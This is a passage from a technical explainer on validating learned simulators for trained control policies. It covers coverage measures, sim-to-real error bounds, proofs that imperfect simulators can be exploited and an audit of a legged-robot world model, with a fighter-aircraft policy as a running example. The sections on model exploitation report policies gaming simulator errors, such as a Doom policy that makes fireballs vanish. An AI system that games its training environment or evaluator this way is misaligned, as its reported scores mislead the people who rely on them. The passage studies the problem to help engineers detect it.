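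All of these figures depend on how finely the engineer divides the states, so a coefficient of 20 means little without a description of the cells. Suppose region B consists of ten smaller cells with two validation points in each, and the policy spends all of its 40% in one of them. The ratio in that cell is 0.40/0.002 = 200. Dividing cells further can never lower the largest ratio, because the ratio of a large cell is an average of the ratios inside it.

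### What 1,000 validation points are worth

Reweighting corrects the average but makes it noisier, because a few points carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 980 of 1,000 validation points have a weight of 0.61 and the other 20 have a weight of 20, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,367. Then $n_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000{,}000/8{,}367 \approx 120$, so the reweighted average is roughly as precise as one from 120 points drawn from the policy's own visits. *P3O* (2019) defines the measure in these terms and uses it to decide how far a learning program can rely on old data.

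Even 120 may be too high, because the formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for where the errors vary. If the simulator's error is nearly constant in ordinary flight and erratic near the stall, the precision depends on the 20 validation points near the stall. A sample of 50 points from the policy's own visits would also contain about 20 near the stall, so the 1,000 validation points would give only about as much precision as those 50.

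Engineers sometimes cap large weights to reduce the noise. In this example, capping them at 10 improves the effective sample size from 120 to 270 but makes the error estimate less accurate. The estimate falls from 0.126 to 0.083, which is too low, because the cap reduces the weight of the points where the simulator is worst.

### Distances to the nearest validation point

Density ratios do not show how far outside the data a policy has gone. A turn at an angle of attack half a degree beyond the highest recorded one has an infinite ratio, and so does a turn 20 degrees beyond it. Nearest-neighbour distance separates the two cases. For each state and action that the policy visits, the engineer finds the closest validation point and records

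$$D(x) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left( \frac{x_j - x_{ij}}{c_j} \right)^2},$$

where $x_j$ is the policy's value of variable $j$, $x_{ij}$ is its value at validation point $i$, and $c_j$ sets the scale. Take a visit at 300 knots and an angle of attack of 25 degrees, with the nearest validation point at 310 knots and 14 degrees. If 20 knots and 2 degrees each count as one unit, the distance is 5.5, nearly all of it from the angle of attack. The result is easy to act on, since it points to the variable that the next test flight should change. Singh measured distances of this kind for a walking robot.

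These distances can be summarised as the share of visits with no validation point nearby, which requires a radius for "nearby". One way to choose the radius is to leave out one recorded flight at a time and measure how far each of its points lies from the nearest point in the other flights. If 95% lie within 1.2 units, a policy visit more than 1.2 units from every validation point is unusual by the standard of the data. Leaving out single points instead of whole flights would make the radius far too small, because neighbouring time steps of one flight are almost identical. A radius chosen this way doesn't account for how quickly the simulator's errors change. If they change sharply within 1.2 units, a validation point at that distance is poor evidence of the simulator's accuracy at the visited state.

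A validation report needs both distances and ratios, because ratios show when a region has few validation points for the time the policy spends there, and distances may not. The 20 points near the stall could be spaced so evenly that every visit has a neighbour. The uncovered share would then be zero, even though only 20 points cover the region where the policy spends 40% of its time.

### Training a classifier to separate the datasets

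An engineer can also mix equal numbers of validation points and policy visits and train a classifier to predict which dataset each point came from. If its accuracy is no better than 50% on points held back from training, the classifier has found no difference between the datasets. In the two-region example, the best classifier labels every point near the stall "policy" and every other point "validation". It correctly labels 40% of the policy's visits and 98% of the validation points, or 69% overall.

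The classifier also estimates density ratios. If it gives a point a probability $p$ of coming from the policy, the estimated ratio is $p/(1-p)$. Near the stall the correct probability is 0.40/0.42, or about 95%, which recovers the ratio of 20. Training a classifier is often easier than estimating two separate densities over many variables.

| Measure | Dogfight policy | More cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
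| Density ratio in ordinary flight | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Density ratio near the stall, also the maximum | 20 | 2.5 |
| Effective size of 1,000 validation points | 120 | 956 |
| Best classifier accuracy | 69% | 51.5% |

The policy reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 points to 120, even though an accuracy of 69% suggests only a mild difference between the datasets. Accuracy depends on how many points differ between the datasets, while the effective sample size also depends on how rarely the validation data include the states the policy visits most.

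A classifier can also reach high accuracy when the validation data cover the policy's states well. Real recordings contain sensor noise, and logged simulator states may contain none, so the classifier could separate them perfectly by noise alone, however the aircraft flies. Its ratios would then go to zero or infinity. Adding realistic noise to the simulated visits, or giving the classifier only smoothed variables, removes this difference. The engineer should also keep each flight entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, for the same reason as with distances.

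### A guarantee from 459 samples

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) bounds the simulator's error without assuming anything about the error's shape. The procedure draws $N$ independent pairs of a state and a command from a fixed sampling distribution. For each pair, it runs the real system and the model for one model time step and records the distance between the results. The largest distance is the estimated bound. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, this bound is at least as large as the error on a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the sampling distribution.

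If the estimate is too small for more than 1% of the distribution, all $N$ samples must have missed that part, and the chance of this is at most $0.99^N$. For $N = 459$ this is just under 1%, so 459 samples give a limit that holds for 99% of the distribution at 99% confidence. The required number of samples does not depend on how many variables the state has, which is a major advantage over test designs that are hard to fill with seven factors.

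The team tried this on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. They modelled each robot as a unicycle with only a position and a heading. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, guaranteed with 95% confidence to hold for 99.5% of the distribution. A larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with this result. The team then tested controllers in a simulation that added random disturbances up to the size of the measured gap. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 randomized hardware tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one.

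The sampling distribution suited that use because the team sent each robot to random positions with random commands, and the robots' tasks involved driving around the same floor. A fighter policy might spend much of its time in states that make up a very small part of the distribution. Suppose flight near the stall makes up 0.1% of the distribution. Then 459 samples have a 63% chance of containing none of it. In that case, the estimated gap would come entirely from ordinary flight, and a policy that spends 40% of its time near the stall could exceed it on 40% of its steps. The guarantee would still be correct, because the stall region lies within the 1% of the distribution that it leaves out.

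The ratio of the policy's visit density to the sampling density determines how much the validation guarantee can weaken. If the largest ratio is 20, exceptions that make up 1% of the sampling distribution can make up as much as 20% of the policy's visits. Keeping them to 1% of the visits would mean reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05%, which takes about 9,200 samples. Sampling from the policy's own real visits would take 459.

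Two other conditions are hard to meet in an aircraft. The samples must be independent, so 459 consecutive time steps from a nine-second turn do not count as 459 samples. Akella and colleagues held each random command for a while before the next measurement so that successive samples would be nearly independent. The guarantee also covers only a single step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance of exceeding it at least once in 50 steps, or one second of flight, would be about 39%.

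### Choosing a distance in many dimensions

The distance between two points depends heavily on the scale chosen for each variable. In the example above, 20 knots and 2 degrees each counted as one unit, and the distance was 5.5. If 5 knots and 10 degrees count as one unit instead, the same two points are 2.3 units apart and most of the distance comes from speed. A common choice is to divide each variable by its spread in the validation data, but that spread reflects how the test pilot flew and may be unrelated to the simulator's errors. A better scale for each variable is the size of change that noticeably affects the simulator's error or the outcome of the fight. Choosing it takes some knowledge of the errors, so engineers will usually have to start with a guess and revise it.

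Some variables should get no weight. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static copies the scene poorly but still predicts the policy's score perfectly if the static affects neither the reward nor the motion. Similarly, an aircraft's distance north of its airfield probably matters little in a dogfight, while its position relative to the opponent matters a great deal.

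Each variable the engineer keeps makes close neighbours rarer. If 1,000 validation points are spread evenly over the full range of every variable, a box that contains one point on average spans 10% of each range with three variables, 50% with ten, and 71% with twenty. In a box that large, the nearest validation point may describe a completely different manoeuvre, and the distances to all points begin to be similar.

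Engineers can reduce the number of variables by checking each part of the simulator separately. An aerodynamic model might need coverage in angle of attack, sideslip, Mach number, rotation rates and control-surface positions, whereas a radar model needs range and viewing angle. This works if the parts interact little or if engineers also test the interactions. Dropping a variable is riskier because it always makes coverage look the same or better, since the largest density ratio cannot rise, the effective sample size cannot fall and no distance can grow.

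Leverage scores, which Steier recommends alongside density ratios, use known structure to measure how far a new point lies outside the data in the directions that matter to a linear model. Suppose lift rises linearly with angle of attack, and engineers have one measurement at each whole degree from 2 to 10. The leverage is 0.11 in the middle of the data, 0.38 at 10 degrees and 6.1 at 25 degrees, so measurement noise would affect a prediction at 25 degrees far more. When the relationship is linear, a few well-spaced points can cover a wide range. But lift does not stay linear through a stall, and the leverage score does not detect this. Steier similarly cautions that applying guarantees for linear models to arbitrary neural network features can give misleading confidence.

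### Hidden conditions, memory and opponents

Two flights can match on every recorded variable and still develop differently, because the log may omit conditions such as ice on the wing or a worn actuator. Coverage measures then treat a validation point as a close neighbour even though it comes from a physically different situation. Repeated tests from the same recorded state help reveal this problem. If the aircraft's responses vary by more than the measurement noise, the state description is missing a relevant variable.

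The policy may also lack information that the simulator has. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) extends the simulation lemma to policies that receive only observations and may use the whole observation history. The bound gains a second error term for the difference between the real and simulated sensors, again averaged over the states the policy visits. For the interceptor drone, that term would include the camera's range errors. Engineers can often measure sensor error after a flight, because ground radar or satellite positioning could supply the target's true position even when the policy did not have it.

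A policy with memory can act differently in the same state, depending on what came before. The engineer could treat the last half-second as part of the state, but 25 time steps of 12 variables make 300 numbers, far too many for nearest-neighbour distances to be useful. Using a few summaries of that history instead, such as the recent peak in pitch rate, keeps the number of variables small but may leave out what the policy responds to.

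Density ratios over whole histories grow even faster, because they multiply. If the recorded action at each of 50 steps is 1.2 times as likely under the policy as under the pilot, the ratio for that one second is about 9,100. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) shows this effect in the records of stroke patients, which it uses to evaluate treatment policies that the patients' doctors did not follow. In one analysis, the largest weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴, and 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6. Reweighting single transitions, as in the two-region example, avoids most of this growth, provided that the recorded state contains everything that determines the next state.

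The states a policy visits also depend on its opponent. Suppose the dogfight policy spends 10% of its time near the stall against a passive opponent and 40% against an aggressive one. The ratios near the stall are then 5 and 20. Pooling equal numbers of both fights gives 12.5, which understates the problem against the aggressive opponent, so a report should give coverage for each type of opponent. A human pilot may behave like none of these types, and might even notice that the policy flies badly at low speed and keep forcing the fight there. The coefficient for all possible policies, which is 50 in the example, is more relevant in that case because the opponent strongly influences which states the policy visits.

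## When a policy profits from a simulator's errors

Training can push a policy towards simulator errors that raise its score, just as it pushes the policy towards good manoeuvres. This is called model exploitation, and the best-known example comes from a video game.

### Fireballs that never formed

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy for a scenario from the shooting game Doom entirely outside the real game. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the scenario.

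The pair first recorded 10,000 games of random moves. One neural network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the player's move and its memory of the game so far. Running the second network on its own predictions produced a learned copy of the game.

The policy was a linear rule with 1,088 adjustable numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber searched for good values by trying 64 versions of the rule at a time, scoring each over 16 games and using the scores to generate the next 64. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes the search further.

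In early experiments, this search found a policy whose movements kept the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the player made it disappear by moving in a certain way. The real game has no such move, so the policy had learned to win only what *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the "world-modeled version of the game".

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the model's training data. A player making random moves survives for only about 210 steps, or six seconds, so the recordings probably contain little of what a player who lasts half a minute would encounter. The policy could also read the second network's internal memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's variables. This access helped it find movements that disrupted the predictions. Designers of a flight simulator can avoid this weakness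 by giving the policy only the observations a real aircraft would supply.

To make the learned game harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted its randomness. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and the learned game draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the draws are. At high temperatures fireballs move erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The pair trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

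| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | not reported | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the policy's score was nearly perfect in the learned game and no better than random in the real one. It scored well because the simulated monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the player does, and not because it had found a trick. Almost any policy would survive, so training gives the policy nothing to learn from.

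Raising the temperature to 1.15 produced the best real score, well above the public leaderboard's top score of 820. Scores in the learned simulator and the real game agree most closely at 1.30, yet the policy trained at 1.15 survived 45% longer in the real game. So the simulator that predicts scores most accurately is not always the best one for training. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing policies in the real game. Their 500 test games of Doom cost almost nothing, but 500 test flights would be very expensive.

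### When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation an exact definition. Let $V_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ and $V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected score in reality and in the simulator. For a given task and set of policies, the simulator is exploitable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$V_{\text{real}}(\pi) > V_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > V_{\text{sim}}(\pi).$$

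Anyone choosing between these two by simulated score would pick the worse one. The definition depends only on the order of the scores, so a simulator that adds 15 points to every policy's win rate is inaccurate but not exploitable in this sense.

A simulator with a very small average error can still rank two policies in the wrong order. In a hypothetical dogfight, a steady policy stays in ordinary flight and wins 60% of its fights in both the simulator and reality. A second policy makes five hard turns near the stall. It wins 80% of the fights in which it keeps control through all five turns and loses the rest. The chance of losing control on each turn is 10% in reality but 1% in the simulator, so the second policy wins about 76% of its fights in the simulator and only 47% in reality.

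| | Simulated win rate | Real win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 60% | 60% |
| Hard-turning policy | 0.80 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 76% | 0.80 × 0.90⁵ ≈ 47% |

The simulator's one-step error is 0.09 in a hard turn and zero everywhere else. If hard turns make up 2% of the validation data, the average error is 0.0018, about a ninth of the average in the earlier two-region example. With 1,000 validation points, 20 would be hard turns, and there is a 12% chance that the real aircraft would keep control in all of them, in which case the validation data would contain no sign of the problem.

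Whether the simulator ranks the two policies correctly depends on the number of hard turns per fight. The second policy really would be better with one or two hard turns, winning 72% and 65% of fights respectively. With three, its real win rate drops to 58%, and the simulator's ranking is wrong. The error in each turn is the same, but it has more chances to decide the fight.

This distinction also affects accreditation, because a simulator can rank two versions of a policy correctly while misstating how often each will win. A simulator that adds 15 percentage points to both win rates would be suitable for an agency choosing between the versions, but not for one predicting how often either will win.

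### Why a reversed pair nearly always exists

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversed pairs are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The results exclude two special cases. In the first, all policies score the same in the simulator, or all score the same in reality. This is nearly true of the Doom copy at a temperature of 0.10. In the second, the ranking of all policies, including ties, is the same in the simulator as in reality.

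The simplest result covers non-stationary policies, which may act differently in the same state at different times. Suppose policies A and B have the same real score but B scores higher in the simulator. Since policies don't all have the same real score, some policy C does better or worse in reality than A and B. If C does better, a mixture that randomly chooses before each flight to use C with a small probability, say 1%, and A otherwise beats B in reality. B still scores higher in the simulator if the probability of using C is small enough. If C does worse, mixing a little of it into B instead gives a policy that is worse than A in reality but still scores higher in the simulator. The same argument works when A and B tie in the simulator but not in reality, so whenever the two rankings differ, some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders.

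Stationary policies, which always use the same action probabilities in a given state, are harder to analyse because the space of policies is smaller. The main theorem applies whenever a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy with nearly the same action probabilities in every state.

At each policy, the real score and the simulated score each have a direction in which they increase fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the real score and lowers the simulated one. One step in the direction of that change and one in the opposite direction give a reversed pair of policies. If the directions of fastest increase agree at every policy in the open set, the proof shows that the two scores rank all policies the same way, including those outside the set. The result extends beyond the set because each score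 is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere.

Restricting the set to good policies does not help, because the theorem still applies to all policies whose score is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies.

This is a strong result, but it applies only in a limited way to a trained fighter policy. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions, while an aircraft's speed and attitude vary continuously. A neural network also cannot usually adjust its action in each state independently. The Doom policy had only 1,088 parameters to cover every possible situation, so the policies it could represent need not contain an open set. The proof also compares policies that differ only slightly, so the scores of the reversed pair may differ by only a thousandth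 of a point.

### Choosing among a few finished policies

A program office may have only three finished policies to compare. The theorem doesn't cover finite sets like this, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no general guarantee to replace it. Skalse and colleagues had earlier shown a result for reward functions that one might hope to extend to simulators. Under mild conditions, any finite set of policies has a substitute reward function that ranks them differently from the original without reversing any pair, for example by turning a strict preference into a tie.

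A counterexample with two states and three policies rules that out. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never earns any, and the third earns a reward in only one of the two states. Their order is the same regardless of how the states follow one another, so no simulator can rank them differently from reality, whether by reversing a pair or in any other way.

The counterexample shows only that the guarantee for reward functions doesn't extend to simulators. It doesn't show that finite sets of policies are dangerous, because exploitation is impossible in it. For most finite sets, whether exploitation is possible depends on the particular policies and simulator. An engineer with three candidate policies has to check whether the simulator ranks those three correctly, which is a much smaller task than checking every possible policy.

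### How far ahead a simulator can be trusted

Tiny reversals do little harm, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if the gap between the two policies exceeds $\varepsilon$ both in the simulator and in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's one-step error, measured as total variation distance, is at most $\delta$ in every state. No reversal of that size can then occur as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

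$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, which gives an upper bound $B$ on the error in any policy's simulated score. If one policy scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another in simulation but more than $\varepsilon$ lower in reality, the errors in their simulated scores must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. At least one error must then exceed $\varepsilon$, so such a reversal is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$.

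With a tolerance of 10 points, a one-step error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 37 steps, or about three quarters of a second at 50 steps a second. An error of 0.30 gives 13 steps. The 10-point tolerance is generous, because the maximum score over 37 steps is 37 points, and 10 is more than a quarter of that. If the tolerance is 10% of the maximum score, an error of 0.01 allows only about 12 steps.

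The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. The paper's worst case, which resembles Lobel and Parr's example, has one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives no reward and cannot be left. In reality, one policy stays in the first state forever, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of moving to the second. With an effective horizon of 100, the first policy scores 100 and the other about 50. The simulator assigns the 1% risk to the wrong policy, so it swaps the two scores exactly, even though its one-step error is only 0.01.

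Most simulators do much better than the worst case. The paper gives several three-state examples in which the highest possible score is 10:

| Largest one-step error | Largest reversal | Reversal the theorem rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | none | above 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | above 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | above 8.79 |

The simulator with the largest one-step error had a much smaller reversal than the one with an error of 0.64. The one with an error of 0.14 blended the true transition probabilities with a uniform distribution, which weakened the effect of each action but left the ranking intact. In these examples, the size of the error is a poor guide to whether it changes the ranking. The examples were constructed, two of them by computer search, so they don't show what is typical.

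Shortening the horizon to satisfy the formula can leave the policy maximising the wrong score, even if the simulator matches reality on that score. In the invented dogfight, a score that covers only one hard turn gives the correct order in the simulator, because a single turn does lead to a 72% win rate. But a policy that chooses the turn each time for that reason will make five of them and win 47% of its fights.

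### Whether training finds the reversed pair

These theorems establish only that a reversed pair exists. Training may never get near it, or both policies may be too poor for anyone to consider. We need a further argument to show that optimisation tends to produce policies the simulator overrates.

Part of that argument is statistical, because choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours policies whose simulator errors happen to be positive. Suppose 100 policies have real win rates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation to each. On average, the policy with the best simulated result will win about 68% of the time in the simulator and about 59% in reality. The choice is still useful, since 59% is well above the average policy and not far below the 62.5% expected of the truly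 best one. Overrating the chosen policy is much more common than choosing a bad one.

When the errors are related, the problem is worse in training than this calculation suggests. In the hard-turn example, every policy that turns a little harder gets a little more undeserved credit, so a search that improves the policy in small steps can follow the error to the stall. In Doom, the search did find such an error.

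Spieler and Behnke (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Dream-MPC*. Their method also uses a learned model, but it plans during the task. A policy proposes a few sequences of actions, the model predicts the reward from each, and the method adjusts the actions to increase that reward. The controller carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again, an approach called model predictive control.

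Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation of model errors on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright and whose motion is chaotic. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, the gaps between predicted and actual returns were small, which they suggest is probably due to the short prediction horizon and constant replanning. A penalty for uncertain predictions cannot explain the result, because this version of the method had none.

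The measurement is good evidence against gross overestimation on this task, but it does not show that the model ranked policies correctly. A model can predict the chosen policy's return accurately while underestimating the return of a better one. The controller was also not very successful, with an average return of 147 on a scale that runs to 1,000 in the paper's comparison. It may therefore have spent little time in the high-reward states where exploiting the model's errors would gain the most. And the learned model only had to imitate another simulator, which served as the "real" environment.

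### What separates Doom from the pendulum

| | Doom | Acrobot Swingup |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run on the model's own predictions | 2,100 steps | 15 steps |
| Data for the learned model | Random play only | Random play, then the controller's own attempts |
| Search | 64 policies, 16 full games each, in every round | 5 action sequences, adjusted once at each time step |

The horizon probably accounts for much of the difference. The Doom policy could benefit from an error that increased its reward only hundreds of steps later, and the learned game could drift a long way from anything in the recordings. A 15-step prediction that starts from a true state can drift much less. When Spieler and Behnke tested other versions of their method, a longer horizon sometimes reduced performance, and they suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason. A short horizon does not remove long-range errors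 entirely, because the method adds a learned estimate of all the reward beyond the last predicted step. On a harder task, a running dog with 38 controls, Spieler and Behnke found that such estimates in TD-MPC2, an earlier planning method, were too high early in training and too low by the end.

Replanning discards the errors that have built up in the predicted state, because each new plan starts from the actual state, but it cannot correct a false prediction about the next action. If the fighter in the invented example replanned before each hard turn, the simulator would still predict a 1% chance of losing control, and the hard turn would still look better than steady flight all five times. On the running-dog task, episodes with larger errors in the value estimates had lower returns. The correlation was −0.74 for the policy alone and −0.59 with replanning, which Spieler and Behnke take as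 a sign that replanning reduces the effect of errors. They may be right, but the correlations don't prove it, because a stumble both lowers the dog's return and leaves it in an unfamiliar posture where estimates are poor.

The strength of the search also matters. Each round of the Doom search played 1,024 complete games and kept whatever survived longest. The pendulum planner evaluated its model only 75 times per decision and stayed close to the actions its policy proposed, whereas two earlier planning methods used 120,000 evaluations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pendulum's policy had also trained inside the learned model, over many short stretches. But Spieler and Behnke found that extra rounds of optimisation could reduce performance on some tasks, as one would expect if the extra search were finding errors in the model.

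By these criteria, the policy that Pope and colleagues trained for DARPA's dogfights is more like the Doom policy than the pendulum controller. It trained in simulated fights of up to 15,000 steps, and the simulator was not corrected with data from real flights during training. Unlike the Doom copy, this simulator calculated motion from the equations of flight, which should rule out errors as strange as a vanishing fireball. But wrong values for drag or lift near the stall could still make the reward for a hard turn too high.

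## An audit of a walking robot's learned simulator

The Doom experiment tested one learned simulator against the game it copied. In November 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, published a test of several hundred learned simulators for a four-legged robot, some trained from scratch and others made by altering existing ones. Singh measured how well they predicted the robot's motion, then trained policies in 33 of them and checked whether the policies could walk. Several of the simulators with the lowest short-range errors produced policies that fell.

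The audit is reported in a preprint by one author, and no independent group has reproduced it. However, the code and results are public, and Singh fixed the decision rules for the main tests before running them. The paper also lists nine claims that Singh withdrew after further checks.

### The robot and its learned simulator

The robot, ANYmal D, has three motorised joints in each leg. A policy sends each of the 12 joints a target position 50 times a second so that the robot follows a velocity command (a requested walking speed and turning rate). The state consists of 45 numbers. Nine describe the body's velocity, rotation and tilt, and the other 36 give each joint's angle, speed and torque.

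In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) replaced the usual physics simulator with a neural network that predicts the next state from the last 32 states and joint commands. They trained it to predict eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as inputs. They then trained each policy on 4,096 imagined robots at once, with each robot starting from a recorded state and moving for 100 steps, or two seconds, using only the network's predictions. The resulting policies walked on the real robot, and Li and colleagues report the same reward for following commands, 0.90, as for a policy trained in a conventional simulator.

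The researchers also saw policies exploit the network's errors. Early in training, the predicted reward was higher than the true reward. When they kept updating the network with the policy's own attempts, the policy failed more than 20 times on average, so they ran this stage in simulation to protect the robot.

In the follow-up paper, *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) gave the network five output heads that each predict the next state. Training subtracts the spread between the five predictions, multiplied by a weight, from the reward, which discourages the policy from entering states where the predictions differ. A weight of 1 worked. With a weight of 0.5 or less, policies scored well in the learned simulator but collided with things or failed to walk outside it. With a weight of 2 or more, they stood still or barely moved.

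### Ten recordings without a fall

Singh started from the code, one data file and one trained five-head network (the released model) that Li's team had released. A network rebuilt from the papers and the code exactly matched the released code's outputs, losses and gradients. Later differences in behaviour therefore came from the training method or the data.

The data file holds 200 seconds of simulated walking in ten episodes of 20 seconds. The robot trots on flat ground throughout, follows about twenty velocity commands and never falls. The eight episodes that Singh usually trained on contain 7,991 transitions, about 0.13% of the 6 million that Li and colleagues report using. Their training data included falls, which they trained their network to predict.

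Nobody outside the original team knows what data the released model was trained on. That data may include these ten episodes, so the model's errors on them might be lower than on new data.

The released evaluation code also paired each state with the joint command from one step (a fiftieth of a second) too early. This timing error inflated the released model's measured error by 55% at one step and 37% at 32 steps. The same mistake could occur when replaying a pilot's stick inputs in a flight simulator.

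### Errors at one step and over two seconds

In teacher forcing, every prediction a simulator makes during training starts from a recorded state. Li's team instead trained their simulator on its own predictions. Singh compared the two methods by holding out each of the ten episodes once. The table also shows results after setting the smallest 30% of a network's weights to zero. Skill in the table is the network's advantage over predicting no change, so a negative value means the network did worse than that prediction.

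| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to training on own predictions | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept after removing 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

An engineer who checked only one-step predictions would choose teacher forcing and would also accept the reduced network. At 100 steps, the length of the policy's training runs, the teacher-forced simulator has twice the error of the one trained on its own predictions, and the reduced network has lost most of its skill. At 368 steps, the simulator trained on its own predictions did better on all ten held-out episodes. Teacher forcing's one-step advantage is less certain, since it appeared on only six of the ten.

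The reversal happens because the network, in use, receives its own slightly wrong predictions as input. Singh measured how quickly a tiny difference between two runs of the same simulator grows. For networks trained to predict one step ahead, the growth rate was 0.61 per second, so a small difference more than triples in two seconds. For networks trained to predict eight steps ahead, the rate was −0.43 per second, so the difference shrinks by more than half in the same time.

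Among 57 simulators that Singh trained, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps. The rank correlation was −0.50, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Error at eight steps predicted error at 100 much better, with a correlation of 0.84 over a larger group that included compressed copies. The rate at which small differences grow was a less dependable guide. The released model amplifies them at 0.70 per second, yet its errors are low.

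### What the spread between predictions measures

If the spread between the five heads were a calibrated standard deviation, the true value would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. Singh (2026) tested this on the released model in an earlier preprint on the same system, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. At 100 steps, the true value fell within that range only 4.6% of the time.

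The spread still ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error at 100 steps. Part of that correlation arises because both quantities tend to grow during a run, but the spread also ranked errors better than counting steps did. A policy trainer can therefore use it to tell which predictions are worse, but not how wrong they are.

Singh found several reasons for the poor scale. The five heads share 89% of the parameters behind any one prediction. They can differ only in how they turn the same internal state into a prediction, so an error in the shared part affects all of them. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head at each step, which stops their predictions from drifting apart. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half of what it should be.

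Each head also predicts its own standard deviation $\sigma$, which is meant to capture randomness in the robot's motion. The training code draws a random value around the head's mean prediction $\mu$ and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. With $\epsilon$ as standard normal noise, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

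The training formula is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, however random the robot's motion is, so it would produce low values of $\sigma$ in any case. Li and colleagues took the low values as a sign that the environment had little randomness. The policy's reward does not use this estimate, so the mistake affects only the team's conclusions about the robot.

The scale of the spread does affect the reward. A larger penalty weight would correct a spread that was too small by a constant factor, but the factor needed for 68% coverage grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps, so no single weight is right for the whole run. Singh did not train policies with a corrected penalty, so the size of the effect on walking is unknown.

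### A second physics model for testing policies

Singh needed to test whether policies could walk outside the learned simulators, but had no robot and lacked the graphics processor required to run the simulator that produced the recordings. Singh instead used a hand-built model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, with friction and three other constants tuned to the recordings. "Reality" in the walking tests is therefore another simulator, and errors in it could change which policies appear to work.

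This test physics did badly in open-loop validation. When Singh replayed recorded joint commands in it, the error at 100 steps was 1.04, compared with 0.69 for predicting no change. Yet a walking policy that Li's team had released fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. It followed velocity commands to within 0.069 metres per second, close to the 0.072 in the recordings. A policy corrects its next step when the simulated robot drifts off course, which replayed commands can't do. An engineer who rejected the test physics for its open-loop error would have discarded a model in which a good policy walks well.

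Singh scored new policies on how closely they followed their commands. At each step, if the body's horizontal velocity is $v$ and its turning rate is $\omega$, and the command asks for $c$ and $c_\omega$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v - c\|^2 + (\omega - c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right),$$

and it is zero for the rest of the episode after a fall. Walking half a metre per second too slowly earns 0.37. The released policy averages 0.942 and a robot that stands still averages 0.069.

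An earlier experiment showed why standing still must score so low. Singh trained policies in the released model and in eight compressed copies of it, and at first judged them by the reward used in training. Policies from the two most damaged copies never moved, so they never fell, and those copies ranked third and fourth of the nine models. By the walking score, only the released model and its two least compressed copies produced walking policies. Those three also had the lowest one-step errors, so a one-step check can at least detect severe damage.

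### Why policies from the rebuilt simulators fell

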